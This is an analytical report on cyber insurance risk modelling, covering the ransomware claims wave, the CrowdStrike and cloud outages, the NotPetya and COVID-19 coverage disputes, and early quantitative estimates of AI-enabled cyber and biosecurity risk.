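Insurers usually estimate separate claims from their own records. A Cyber Industry Steering Group white paper on attacks against many clients describes small individual losses as frequent and "highly predictable", but they are predictable only while the underlying rate is stable. If an insurer expects 200 independent claims, chance alone would seldom move the number by more than about 30 in either direction, so a rise to 300 means that the rate itself has changed. The rate changed for all insurers at once because attackers shared a profitable method, renting ransomware to one another and collecting payment in cryptocurrency.

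The wave cost much less than a modelled catastrophe would. On the $2.6 billion American portfolio in the 2019 study, a 20-percentage-point rise in the loss ratio would cost $520 million a year, about a thirtieth of the modelled 1-in-200-year loss.

Insurers had not priced in the ransomware wave and bore the unexpected claims for roughly two years, but they could raise prices quickly because most cyber policies last one year. American cyber premiums grew by nearly 61% in 2021, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Guy Carpenter describes "very large" price increases in both 2021 and 2022. Insurers also demanded better security from customers, and by 2022 the loss ratio was back below 50%.

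The higher premiums also left insurers better prepared for a catastrophe. In the 2019 study, the American 1-in-200-year loss was about 6.2 times the value of the portfolio. In CyberCube's model for 2024, the North American loss is about 2.8 times the region's premiums. The figures come from different versions of the model and slightly different regions, but premiums had clearly grown faster than the modelled loss.

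Cyber insurance prices have since fallen. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* reports a fourth consecutive yearly decline, with prices down about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Howden Re (2026), the reinsurance arm of the broker Howden, attributes the low prices to insurers offering more cover than customers want. Fewer ransomware claims can justify a lower premium for ransomware, but not for a worldwide cloud failure.

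### Recent claims and AI-assisted attacks

The broker Marsh found that cyber claims per policy in the United States and Canada fell by 29% in 2025, and ransomware claims by a third, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025*. Marsh partly credited better security, such as requiring more than a password to log in. The cost of the remaining ransomware claims did not fall, and total claims began to rise again late in the year.

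Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that Willis, another broker, found that attacks directly on the insured company accounted for 58% of ransomware notifications but 95% of the cost. Attacks through a supplier made up the other 42% of notifications and 5% of the cost. The average direct attack therefore cost about 14 times as much as the average attack through a supplier. Supplier attacks are the kind that could become a catastrophe, but so far they have mostly produced many small claims. That fits the view that shared failures cost less than the models imply, although the sample includes no catastrophe and so can't show what one would cost.

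Criminals now have AI tools that help them find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Uddagiri, who works on Moody's cyber model, says that skilled attackers can exploit some flaws within hours of their disclosure. He presents the 2026 version of the model as a response to growing dependence on a few technology providers. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that Guy Carpenter's analysts told actuaries that AI alone does not create new single points of failure that matter for catastrophe models, but is likely to make attacks more frequent and more severe. If the analysts are right, AI could cause another wave of separate claims, which the catastrophe models would again leave out.

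Claims data would be slow to reveal such a wave. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer Allianz has confirmed few AI-related losses, but that most insurers are not yet set up to track them. The fall in claims in 2025 doesn't rule out an effect from AI, since better security could have outweighed it. CyberCube has mapped six families of AI losses against eleven types of insurance policy, but left insurers to fill in which policies would pay (Hinton, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, 2026). AI may therefore be another source of silent exposure.

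### Whether the large event is overdue or overestimated

Many insurers believe the catastrophe has not happened yet. Companies depend on fewer and larger suppliers than in 2004, and a hostile state might attack without caring about ransom. Swiss Re argues that "extreme cyber accumulation", its term for simultaneous losses at very many policyholders, by definition exceeds what private insurers can carry (Hinton, *Swiss Re*, 2026).

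Johansmeyer thinks the fears are exaggerated. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* he estimates that the four events of 2023 and 2024 cost a total of $5.7 billion, and he calls such losses "completely manageable". His total for all 24 events since 1998 is slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. The $3.5 trillion Lloyd's scenario is about ten times his total. He argues that exaggerated fears keep investors away from cyber insurance, so as a reinsurance broker he has an interest in the question, and the modelling firms have an interest on the other side.

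His data can support either view, depending on how much weight the early worms deserve. A Pareto curve fitted to all 24 events implies that a loss of at least $250 billion, near the bottom of Lloyd's 2015 range, has a yearly chance of about 1 in 20. The same curve fitted to the seven events since 2009 gives about 1 in 900. The higher estimate is probably too high, because that curve also implies about two events above $100 billion since 1998, and there were none. The lower estimate is based on only seven losses and assumes that a much larger event would follow the same pattern.

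The record of insured losses is also inconclusive, because there is an 82% chance of going ten years without a 1-in-50-year loss. NotPetya and the ransomware wave therefore don't contradict any of the three models, but they show that losses of a few billion dollars can come from policies insurers thought were irrelevant and from attacks that no catastrophe model includes.

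## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. The update supplied 21 input fields where the program expected 20, and the computers crashed, according to Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD outages PCS latest cyber kitty cat events*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. CyberCube's *Five lessons from the CrowdStrike outage* reports that 90% of systems were working again 19 hours later. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights.

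The outage is a better test of a cyber model than most events because, within a week, CyberCube gave its model's estimate of how often a loss of that size would occur. Figures in this section are not adjusted for inflation.

### Estimates of the insured loss

The estimates below all appeared within about two weeks. The Parametrix figure comes from Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*. The figures from the insurer Coalition and Property Claim Services (PCS) come from Artemis' *PCS designates CrowdStrike as a cyber catastrophe loss event*. The broker Guy Carpenter published its own estimate in *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024).

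| Publisher | What the estimate covers | Insured loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft | 540–1,080 |
| CyberCube | Separately sold cyber policies worldwide | 400–1,500 |
| Coalition | American cyber policies | 270–960 |
| Guy Carpenter | Cyber policies worldwide | 300–1,000 |
| PCS | All policies, including silent exposure | Above 250 |

The four ranges overlap between $540 million and $960 million, but Parametrix counted only the largest American companies. If those alone cost insurers at least $540 million, the worldwide loss cannot have been $300 million, the bottom of Guy Carpenter's range. Adrian Cox, chief executive of the cyber insurer Beazley, expected a larger loss, in the low single-digit billions, according to Insurance Insider's *Microsoft/CrowdStrike industry loss likely in low single-digit billions*.

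Some vendors' models simulated only malicious attacks, so they included no event like the outage. Others included accidental failures, but none that closely resembled this one. Guy Carpenter therefore took the nearest simulated events from the vendors' catalogues and adapted them to match the Windows versions affected, CrowdStrike's market share, and the speed and length of the real outage. It counted only claims for lost income, because an accidental crash involves no ransom, stolen data or criminal investigation. Its estimate relies on the vendors' tools, so it is not an independent check on theirs.

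The broker also estimated that a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system could cost insurers $600 million to $2 billion, about twice as much as the CrowdStrike outage. Its 2019 study with CyberCube had estimated that widespread data loss at a leading operating system provider would cost $23.8 billion on American policies alone. The two scenarios probably differ mainly in how many companies they affect.

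Estimates of the economic loss vary more. Parametrix put it at $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, while Cyence gave a range of $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. Johansmeyer prefers Cyence's figure, partly because $5.4 billion would make the outage costlier than WannaCry after inflation. This is weak support, since the usual WannaCry figure is also an early Cyence estimate. He also reports that insurers told him the economic loss was not far above the insured loss. Evidence for a higher figure includes Delta Air Lines' claim, reported by Claims Journal, that it alone lost $500 million, although Delta had hired a lawyer to seek compensation and so had a reason to name a high figure.

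### Waiting periods and cover for accidental failure

Parametrix estimated that insurers would pay 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's loss. Insurance policies pay for an outage that was not caused by an attack only if it meets several conditions.

According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, ordinary business interruption insurance requires physical damage, and a cyber policy covers an accidental crash only if it lists "system failure" as a cause of loss. A company whose own computers kept working but whose payment processor or booking service went down needs a further extension called contingent business interruption. CyberCube noted at the time that many policies did not include system failure cover as standard, and that insurers often set a lower limit for it than for the rest of the policy.

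The policy also has a waiting period, a deductible measured in hours. CyberCube put the usual length at 8 to 12 hours, and Guy Carpenter at 4 to 12. A hypothetical retailer that loses $100,000 of income an hour and is down for 19 hours loses $1.9 million. If its policy has an 8-hour waiting period and pays only for the hours after it, the claim is $1.1 million. A $500,000 limit on system failure would cut the payment to 26% of the loss. If the retailer had repaired its computers in seven hours, it would have received nothing.

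A small change in the length of an outage can therefore greatly change the insured loss. This retailer would claim $100,000 for a nine-hour outage and $200,000 for a ten-hour outage, before the limit is applied. To estimate the total insured loss, a modeller would need to know how quickly each customer recovered and what its policy said, as well as how many computers crashed. Moody's expected that working out the final loss would be a "lengthy process" because insurers do not use standard wording for cyber policies (quoted in Carrier Management, 2024).

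### What insurers are known to have paid

No settled industry total appears to be public, although PCS began collecting claims data from insurers after the outage. By comparison, PCS's total for Hurricane Katrina was public within six weeks. The best public evidence is Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*, which reports that people in the cyber insurance industry called the financial impact "negligible". A loss of $300 million would have been 2% of a year's cyber premiums worldwide, but a loss of $1.5 billion would have been about 10%, which few insurers would call negligible. The final figure is therefore probably near the bottom of the published ranges, and Cox's early estimate was probably too high.

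This evidence is only impressionistic, and some insurance claims remain open. In July 2026, an insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed United Airlines nothing for the outage because third parties had already compensated the airline in full (Patti 2026, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

### A loss expected every two to six years

CyberCube said its model gave a loss on the scale of the outage a return period of two to six years. The shorter period presumably corresponds to the $400 million estimate and the longer one to the $1.5 billion estimate. In the same statement, it said the outage could be the largest single loss in 20 years of affirmative cyber insurance, which covers cyber events explicitly. The table gives the chance that no earlier loss would have been as large.

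| Years before the outage | If such a loss is 1 in 2 years | If such a loss is 1 in 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 69% |

If CyberCube used "return period" to mean the average time between losses, with more than one possible in a year, the chance of no such loss is 0.005% to 4% over 20 years and 8% to 43% over five. Under either definition, 20 years without one would be strong evidence that the model overstated how often such losses occur.

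But the 20-year comparison isn't a fair test of the model, because the return period refers to a loss in dollars on the policies in force in 2024, and insurers had sold far less cyber cover in earlier years. In 2010 a faulty update from another security firm, McAfee, caused a similar large shutdown, according to CLM's *CrowdStrike Event Cyber Losses Could Reach Into Billions*. That shutdown produced no comparable insured loss because few companies had cyber insurance.

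Even five years may be too long a period to compare, because the market was smaller in 2019. The 2019 study by Guy Carpenter and CyberCube used $2.6 billion of premiums to represent the American market, and NAIC puts American premiums for 2024 at $9.14 billion. If the world market grew at the same pace, an outage as severe as CrowdStrike's would have cost insurers only about $110 million to $430 million in 2019. This adjustment is too large, because part of the growth came from higher prices for the same cover. Worldwide premiums had reached $13 billion by mid-2022, close to the $15 billion of 2024, so the last two years before the outage are a fair comparison. Two years without such a loss would not be unusual at either return period.

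The outage also may not have been the largest insured loss. PCS had already classed two earlier events, the MOVEit data theft of 2023 and the 2024 attack on the American payments processor Change Healthcare, as likely to cost insurers more than $250 million each. The CrowdStrike outage was the third such loss in about 15 months. If it cost insurers about $400 million, one of the other two may have been larger, and a loss of that size every two years would be plausible. If it cost them about $1.5 billion, it was probably the largest, but the model gave a loss of that size a return period of six years, so there was a 40% chance of no such loss in the previous five years.

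The record before the outage is therefore consistent with CyberCube's curve for frequent losses, although the 1-in-2 figure looks somewhat high. Estimates of such frequent losses can be tested quickly, since five years with no loss would be enough to reject the 1-in-2 figure at the usual 5% level. Yet Guy Carpenter found that the vendors' models disagree more about frequent losses than about rare ones. In its 2025 comparison, the gap between CyberCube and Moody's is proportionally wider at the 1-in-50 point than at the 1-in-200 point.

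*Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024), a joint paper by Beazley, Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re, describes three deliberately extreme malware attacks, with losses of more than twice the market's yearly premiums. The firms gave the attacks no probabilities because they thought no current data could provide them. CyberCube estimated that the CrowdStrike outage would use up 3% to 10% of premiums, so even a final total for the outage would be weak evidence about losses on that scale.

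Guy Carpenter instead concluded that insurers should worry more about several medium-sized events in one year. It calls these "Kitty Cats" and counted five between May 2023 and August 2024, including CrowdStrike. It estimated that together they could use up more than 10% of the industry's premiums if they fell within one reinsurance contract. An insurer has to use a model's aggregate curve to see this combined loss.

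### The cloud outages of 2025 and 2026

Two later failures provide a partial second test. On October 20, 2025, two automated systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, tried to update the same data at the same time, and services failed for up to about 14 hours. Three days later CyberCube estimated that the outage had affected nearly 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million. The upper figure is about 15 times the lower one, so almost any loss short of a catastrophe would have fallen within the range. CyberCube expected a loss near the lower end, because the outage was short and Amazon was likely to compensate customers.

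Mican writes in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* that Moody's also used the AWS outage to check its cyber model. Such a check can show whether the model correctly identifies which companies depend on a cloud region, but it is weak evidence of the model's accuracy for an outage lasting several days.

The second failure began on November 12, 2026, when Microsoft's email service stopped working for customers in 74 countries. According to Microsoft's preliminary explanation, summarised in Bracewell's *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026), a software defect had been present since July without causing trouble. It triggered the failure when extra traffic arrived while nearly 14% of the servers that handle incoming connections were unavailable. The failure then spread to more than 80% of all such servers. Microsoft had divided the system into partitions to contain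 such a failure, but they did not contain this one. A model that relied on the partitions would have simulated a much smaller outage.

The published estimates of the insured loss differed at least sevenfold. CafeF's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that CyberCube expected less than $100 million, with a cautious ceiling of $350 million, and that the risk modelling firm Kovrr had first suggested as much as $700 million. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million, according to Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026). CyberCube attributed its low figure to limits on cover for accidental failures at suppliers, and to customers who switched to other ways of communicating. Waiting periods cannot explain the figure, because the outage lasted about 36 hours, longer than nearly any waiting period. Many offices had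 work delayed but did not lose the income from it.

If neither outage cost insurers $400 million, and no other shared failure did, then 28 months passed after CrowdStrike without a loss that had a 1-in-2 chance of occurring each year in CyberCube's model. If that figure were right, the chance of such a gap would be about 20%, so the gap adds only a little to the evidence that the figure was too high.

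The next accident of this kind could cost insurers more even if it does no more damage. Tom Dryden of the broker McGill and Partners told Business Insurance, as Infobae reports, that competition had made cover for accidental failures at large technology suppliers common by 2026. A model calibrated only to the CrowdStrike claims would therefore understate what today's policies pay. Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken* reports that the three companies extended their malware model in December 2026 to contingent business interruption, where terms differ widely between policies.

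## Coverage disputes after NotPetya and COVID-19

In 2017 the NotPetya worm caused large claims on property policies that insurers had not priced for cyber attacks. In 2020, after governments ordered closures, thousands of businesses claimed on policies that insurers had not priced for a pandemic. In both cases, the insured losses depended on how courts interpreted the policies as well as on the damage. Figures in this section are not adjusted for inflation.

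### NotPetya claims by type of policy

Property Claim Services (PCS) at first counted only claims on cyber policies, and estimated the drug company Merck's loss at $275 million (Artemis, *PCS puts Merck malware cyber loss estimate at $275m*). By November 2018, after PCS had added claims on other policies, its total for all companies had passed $3 billion, including about $2 billion for Merck (Evans 2018, *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*).

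About 85% of NotPetya's insured loss, roughly $2.6 billion, came from property policies that did not name cyber attacks, according to Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, which PCS published in July 2019. Cyber policies paid just over $300 million, and Artemis reports small losses on professional liability and kidnap and ransom policies. A model that covered only cyber policies would therefore have missed about nine-tenths of the loss, even if it had simulated the worm perfectly.

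Two companies accounted for more than 80% of NotPetya's insured loss. Without them, it would have cost insurers about $600 million at most, which PCS compares to a nasty hailstorm in one American state. The size of the insured loss therefore depended heavily on which companies the worm reached. WannaCry, a month earlier, caused an economic loss of about $4 billion, of which insurers paid only $50–60 million. Applying WannaCry's insured share to NotPetya's $10 billion economic loss would have given an insured loss of about $140 million, a twentieth of PCS's figure.

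PCS's total is uncertain. It includes $2 billion for Merck, which is close to the $275 million on Merck's cyber policies plus the full $1.75 billion limit of its property insurance. But press reports put Merck's loss at $1.4 billion, so insurers may have owed at least $600 million less than PCS counted, and the property policies' $150 million deductible could widen the gap to $750 million. PCS warned in 2019 that a shareholder lawsuit against FedEx over its NotPetya losses could add more than 30% to the total if liability insurers had to pay.

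### Merck and the war exclusion

Merck's 26 property policies were "all risks" policies, which cover every cause of damage that they do not exclude. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total, disrupting the company's manufacturing, research and sales. The policies, quoted in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), counted the corruption of computer data as physical damage, and a separate clause covered income lost when a malicious act stopped the company's computers. *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance* (Bateman, 2020) describes "all risks" property policies as silent about cyber risks, which is only partly right for Merck's. The insurers had agreed to cover damaged data but had apparently not considered how much data one worm could damage.

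Some insurers paid. Others relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents, in peace or war. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible for NotPetya. These insurers read "hostile" as showing ill will or a desire to harm, so the exclusion would cover an attack by a government even without a war.

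Insurers have excluded war since the 18th century because it can damage many policyholders at once and because past claims give no basis for setting a premium. Bateman points out that both reasons could also apply to cyber attacks by states. Merck disputed that Russia was responsible and argued that the exclusion covered only traditional warfare. The trial judge, who ruled for Merck in December 2021, found that insurers knew such attacks were becoming more common but had left the wording virtually unchanged for many years.

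The appeals court upheld that decision in May 2023. Under New Jersey law, an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly. The judges held that this exclusion required military action, and they compared the attack with earlier war cases. An insurer did not have to pay after a flare from an aircraft on a military operation burned down a civilian milk plant near Saigon, but insurers did have to pay after hijackers blew up an empty Pan Am airliner. The judges found that NotPetya was not sufficiently linked to military action, because the attackers had targeted a civilian accounting software company and its civilian customers.

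This is the most debatable part of the ruling. Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, and the American government blamed the Russian military for the worm. Even K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), written by lawyers who welcomed the decision, describes the attack as arising from that conflict. But the insurers could have explicitly excluded cyber attacks, and their reading of "hostile" would have let them refuse claims for almost any harmful act by a state.

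By then only eight insurers were still disputing the claim, with $699 million at stake, just under 40% of Merck's property cover. New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear their appeal, but the parties settled in January 2024, just before the hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) says the case could have set a national precedent. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

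### Mondelez and Zurich

The snack company Mondelez lost more than $100 million when NotPetya damaged 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops. Its property policy with Zurich explicitly covered damage to data from the "malicious introduction of a machine code". According to Mondelez's complaint, summarised in Lawfare's *What Mondelez v. Zurich May Reveal About Cyber Insurance*, Zurich rejected the claim in June 2018 solely because of the war exclusion, withdrew the rejection in July to resume talks, and raised new defences in October. Mondelez sued in Illinois that month. It argued that a warlike action must involve armed conflict that can cause physical violence, according to AM Best's *Zurich ‘War Exclusion’ Lawsuit Remains in Limbo* (2022).

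Mondelez and Zurich settled during the trial, in October 2022 (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*), and did not disclose the terms (SC Media, *Snack giant settles with insurer over $100 million claim*). The two lawsuits produced one appeal ruling, which binds only New Jersey's lower courts and does not define which cyber attacks the exclusion would cover.

If courts had applied the exclusion to all of Merck's property insurance, PCS's total would have fallen from about $3 billion to about $1.3 billion. Even a modeller who knew in 2017 exactly how much damage NotPetya would do could not have known which total would be right.

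### "Physical loss or damage" in American courts

COVID-19 raised the question of what counts as damage. Most American commercial property policies pay for lost income only if "physical loss or damage" to property causes it. A fire that closes a restaurant qualifies. In 2020 a restaurant could lose all its customers because of a government order while its building and kitchen were undamaged.

Policyholders mainly argued that the virus causes damage by physically altering surfaces and the air inside a building. They also argued that "loss" must mean something different from "damage", so an owner who cannot use a building has lost it. Major League Baseball and its 30 clubs made both arguments in a claim for billions of dollars. Insurers replied that "physical" applies to both words. In June 2021 a Philadelphia court agreed with the insurers, holding that loss of use must have a direct link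 to the physical condition of the building, according to Crowell & Moring's *Insurers' COVID-19 Notepad* (2021).

Many policies also excluded losses caused by viruses. The industry had drafted a standard virus exclusion in 2006, after SARS, but not every insurer used it. Tom Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tracks the lawsuits. The table gives his count of early rulings, up to October 29, 2020, on insurers' requests to dismiss a case before trial. The count comes from the same website as Baker (2021), *Update on Dismissals and Answers in the Covid Business Interruption Coverage Cases*.

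| Policy | Judge dismissed the case | Judge let the case continue |
|---|---|---|
| With a virus exclusion | 24 | 5 |
| Without a virus exclusion | 7 | 9 |

Insurers won 83% of these rulings when the policy had a virus exclusion and 44% when it did not. There were few rulings, and a judge who lets a case continue has not decided that the insurer must pay. Still, the exclusion seems to have made the outcome much more predictable. It did not settle every case, because insurers used different wordings. An Orlando gynaecologist's case survived because the judge found his policy's virus exclusion ambiguous, while a California judge dismissed a case in which the exclusion was much broader.

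Insurers did better as the cases went on. Claims Journal reported that the tracker listed about 2,227 lawsuits by the end of February 2022, of which 1,974 involved business interruption. The legal news service Law360 reported in an undated count of federal cases that judges had dismissed 515 and ruled for insurers without a trial in another 130, together nearly half of the total. Policyholders had voluntarily dropped 237. Federal appeals courts had consistently sided with insurers, and the insurer won the only federal case to reach a jury.

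Baker warns that his tracker misses many cases in state courts, which lawyers generally consider friendlier to policyholders. The counts also weight every lawsuit equally, regardless of how much money was at stake. Still, the overall result is clear enough to conclude that most American insurers had correctly judged what their policies covered.

### The British test case

Many British policies had extensions that paid for lost income without physical damage. Disease clauses covered losses from a notifiable disease, one that doctors must report to the authorities, if it occurred within a set distance of the business, typically 25 miles. Denial-of-access clauses covered losses when a public authority prevented the use of the premises. Hybrid clauses required both a disease and a restriction. Insurers argued that these clauses covered local incidents, not a national lockdown.

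The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how insurers treat customers, took eight insurers to court on behalf of policyholders over 21 sample policy wordings. The result could affect about 370,000 policyholders, according to 12KBW's *The Supreme Court COVID-19 business interruption insurance decision in a nutshell* (2021). The High Court ruled mostly for the policyholders in September 2020, and the Supreme Court went further in their favor on January 15, 2021. The Supreme Court explains its reasoning in its summary of *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021).

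The majority agreed with the insurers that a disease clause covered only the effects of cases within 25 miles of the insured premises. The insurers then argued that those cases had not caused the lockdown, because the government would have closed every pub in the country even if nobody within 25 miles of a pub in Devon had been ill. Under this "but for" test, the insurer would owe nothing.

The court rejected the "but for" test for this situation. If all ten members of a committee vote for a motion that needs six votes, it would have passed even if any one of them had voted against it, so the test leads to the absurd conclusion that no vote caused the result. The judges reasoned similarly that the government had acted because of all the cases in the country, and that each was an equally effective cause. A policyholder therefore had to show only that at least one case had occurred within the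 policy's radius by the time of the government's measure.

The insurers had also asked the court to weigh the cases inside the circle against those outside. A circle with a 25-mile radius covers about 1,960 square miles, roughly 4% of England, so the cases outside would nearly always have outweighed those inside. The judges called this approach unworkable.

The ruling meant that insurers could face many claims at once. If an insurer has 10,000 policies with a disease clause, and each business has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of closing because of a local outbreak, the insurer would expect about ten claims a year. If a national lockdown also counts, nearly all 10,000 businesses could claim in the same month. Insurers that misjudged their coverage therefore also underestimated how many losses could occur together.

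The court also limited the use of "trends clauses", which adjust a claim for what the business would have earned anyway. Suppose a café normally earned £20,000 a month, but fear of the virus would have cut this to £5,000 even if it had stayed open. An insurer that adjusted for the pandemic would pay £5,000 for a month's closure. The judges ruled that the adjustment must ignore the effects of COVID-19, so the café would receive £20,000.

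Insurers had good reason to expect a different answer. In a 2010 case about a New Orleans hotel damaged by Hurricane Katrina, an English court ruled that the insurer need not pay for income the hotel would have lost anyway because of the damage to the city. Two of the Supreme Court judges had helped to decide that case, one as an arbitrator and the other as the judge. They now concluded that it was wrong, and the court overruled it. A modeller who asked a good lawyer about these clauses in 2019 might well have been told that the insurers were right.

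### Payments after the ruling

The FCA's last monthly figures on the claims, from 2022, appear in the Australian news report *UK final BI settlements reach $1.8 billion*, whose title is in Australian dollars. Insurers had paid £1.05 billion on 31,478 settled claims, an average of about £33,000. They had also made interim payments of £303 million on 2,798 unsettled claims, an average of about £108,000, so the larger claims were taking longer. Insurance Age's *FCA data shows 19% of BI insurance claimants still waiting* later reported that 34,506 of 42,586 claimants with accepted claims had received full payment.

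The number of accepted claims equals about 12% of the 370,000 policyholders whom the ruling could have affected. The £1.35 billion paid by then was about 4% of the $44 billion that the broker Howden counted for COVID-19 worldwide. The ruling was therefore very important to the businesses that were paid, but it did not cause the enormous losses that some forecasters had feared in 2020. Some insurers deducted government support from claim payments, which prompted complaints, according to the FCA's *Statement on non-damage BI settlements and deductions in relation to government support*.

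Insurers had trouble finding out which clauses their policies contained. An FCA review criticised their records of policy wordings. *The COVID Year* (Buchanan, Bozman and Twose, 2021) reports that after the ruling insurers used text-search software to look for similar clauses in their own policies. It also notes that reinsurers had no catastrophe models for these losses and recommends estimating them from each company's market share. An accurate model would have needed a reliable list of which policies contained which clause.

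The dispute then moved to reinsurers, who often pay only when the losses from one event exceed a set amount. Reinsurers and their clients had to decide whether the event was the virus or each lockdown, much as the insurers of the World Trade Center had argued over whether the attacks were one occurrence or two.

### New wordings for cyber attacks and disease

British regulators had begun to worry about silent cyber exposure before NotPetya. In July 2017, days after the attack, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers' finances, published rules it had drafted the year before. These told insurers to identify and manage the cyber risk in all their policies. Lloyd's went further and required its syndicates to state in each policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses. The rule applied to property insurance from January 2020 and to other types in stages after that.

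In 2022 Lloyd's also told its underwriters to exclude some cyber attacks by states. According to The Record's *Merck settles with insurers who denied $700 million NotPetya claim*, the rule covers attacks linked to war and those that "significantly impair the ability of a state to function". Policyholders can therefore no longer argue that the exclusion applies only to physical warfare. But insurers must still show that a state was behind the attack, and courts may have to decide how much impairment is significant. Lawyers could easily disagree about whether NotPetya impaired Ukraine that much.

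For disease, insurers mostly added exclusions, so businesses that had relied on a disease clause in 2020 may no longer have one.

### Better models or uninsured losses

The new wordings probably made models of insured losses more accurate, mostly by reducing those losses. If every property policy had excluded cyber attacks in 2017, and companies had bought no additional cyber cover, NotPetya would have cost insurers about $300 million instead of $3 billion. A model of cyber policies alone would have included almost all of the $300 million. Merck would have received about $275 million for a loss of $1.4 billion. The economic loss would still have been $10 billion.

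Some of the risk has moved to cyber policies, where insurers charge for it and can add up their limits. Bateman found that cyber policies usually have much lower limits than property policies, so they only partly replace property cover for the largest companies. Insurers can fairly reply that Merck got its high limits at that price only because nobody had charged for the risk, and that an insurer that covers too many unpriced losses may be unable to pay anyone.

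The war exclusions are less helpful to modellers, who must now estimate whether a state was responsible and whether a court would accept the evidence, as well as how far the malware spreads. If a $20 billion attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the exclusion has a 50% chance of applying to all of it, the attack adds $100 million to the average annual loss instead of $200 million. The insurer would still pay either $20 billion or nothing, and no claims data exist for estimating the 50%.

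Bateman proposes replacing the exclusion with two others. One would exclude extreme cyber catastrophes based on their scale and type, whoever caused them, and would apply to accidents as well as attacks. The other would exclude cyber losses in places where fighting is taking place. This approach would be easier to model, since modellers can estimate the size of an event better than the identity of an attacker. But policyholders would be less certain of their cover, because a company's claim could depend on how much damage the same event did to everyone else. Bateman therefore says governments may need to provide a backstop, as they do for terrorism.

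## Estimates of AI risk put to the same tests

Researchers who estimate the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause are in much the same position as the terrorism modellers of 2002, with almost no losses to learn from and many probabilities taken from experts. But one set of their forecasts can already be compared with what happened, and their lists of scenarios can be checked against an incident in July 2026. Unless stated otherwise, amounts in this section are economic losses and are not adjusted for inflation.

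### How researchers get the numbers

The research organisation SaferAI has built nine models of cyber crime in which the attackers use AI. In each model, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply together the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the cost of a successful attack. They estimate these factors for a world without useful AI from crime statistics and past cases. They then estimate how much each factor would rise if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks in two public tests, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

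Nine cybersecurity experts, of 43 invited, answered that question for one of the nine models. Each gave about 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them, much as the experts behind AIR's terrorism model did. For the other eight models, the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, to answer as five invented specialists. On the one model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates from the eight models that rely on simulated experts may therefore be too low.

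In two of the nine models, giving attackers the best AI of 2025 reduced the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower and less skewed than the baseline ranges and so lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a procedure rather than a set of figures, adapted from a method that engineers use for nuclear plants. Assessors sample an AI system's possible hazards by going through its aspects in turn, trace chains of cause and effect forwards and backwards, and record their reasons and uncertainty in a workbook. Any resulting probability depends on who fills in the workbook.

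A third approach is to ask people for the final probability without modeling the causal steps. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* described a survey about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

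### One ransomware estimate, step by step

SaferAI's most detailed example is a gang of about ten criminals who rent ransomware, break in through unpatched software, and both steal and encrypt the victim's data. They target companies with 75 to 250 employees.

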